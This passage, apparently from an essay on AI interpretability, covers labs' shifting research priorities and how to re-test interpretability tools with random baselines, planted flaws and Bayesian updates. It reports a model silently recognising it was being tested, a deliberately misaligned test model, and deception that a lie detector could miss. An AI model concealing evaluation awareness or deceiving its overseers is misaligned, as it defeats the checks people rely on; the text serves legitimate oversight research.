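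Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding models, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction more out of need than disappointment, because investigators want to know why models misbehaved in recent incidents and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Three days before the update, Amodei had announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

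The two laboratories' judgements against the ambitious programme are not independent, because Nanda and colleagues discussed their approach with Lindsey and used his team's audit of Sonnet 4.5 as their leading example. There is also still interest in the programme. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

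### What to test again first

A random baseline should come first, because it takes little effort and because top-activating examples and sparse dictionaries both looked convincing until someone compared them with one. Anyone with access to the new model's weights can randomize a copy and run the tool on it. Others can use shuffled labels or random directions of the same length. The baseline should be computed afresh for each new model, because results on random Pythia models came closer to those on trained ones as size increased, so a baseline from a smaller predecessor could make the tool look better than it is.

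The next test is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the tool helps find it. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a similar test of a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the training data.

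The test should include copies with nothing planted, because saliency maps flagged image classifiers that did not use the suspected cue. It should also include traits that are hard to spot. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only open admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss real deception.

If a tool passes both tests, its user can alter the activations it identifies, with random directions as a control, and compare its results with those from a plain probe or a direct question to the model. These comparisons should use the user's own data, because a probe's threshold often fails on a new dataset even when the probe still ranks examples well. At least some of the prompts should look like ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not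 say so, so a model's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it takes the prompts for ordinary use.

The results can then update the base rate. Suppose 90% of tools that predict changes on the new model pass these checks, as do 20% of those that don't. A pass multiplies the odds that a tool works by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

| Starting estimate | Chance | After a pass | After a failure |
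|---|---|---|---|
| Table plus five unpublished failures | 41% | 76% | 8% |
| Table as it stands | 58% | 86% | 15% |
| Refusal recipe on 11 models | 85% | 96% | 41% |

The 90% and 20% figures are invented, and a user would have to estimate the real ones from planted traits and random baselines. With the invented figures, the estimates start 44 percentage points apart, and a pass narrows the gap to 20. After a failure, the tool is probably unreliable on the new model, even under the most optimistic starting estimate.
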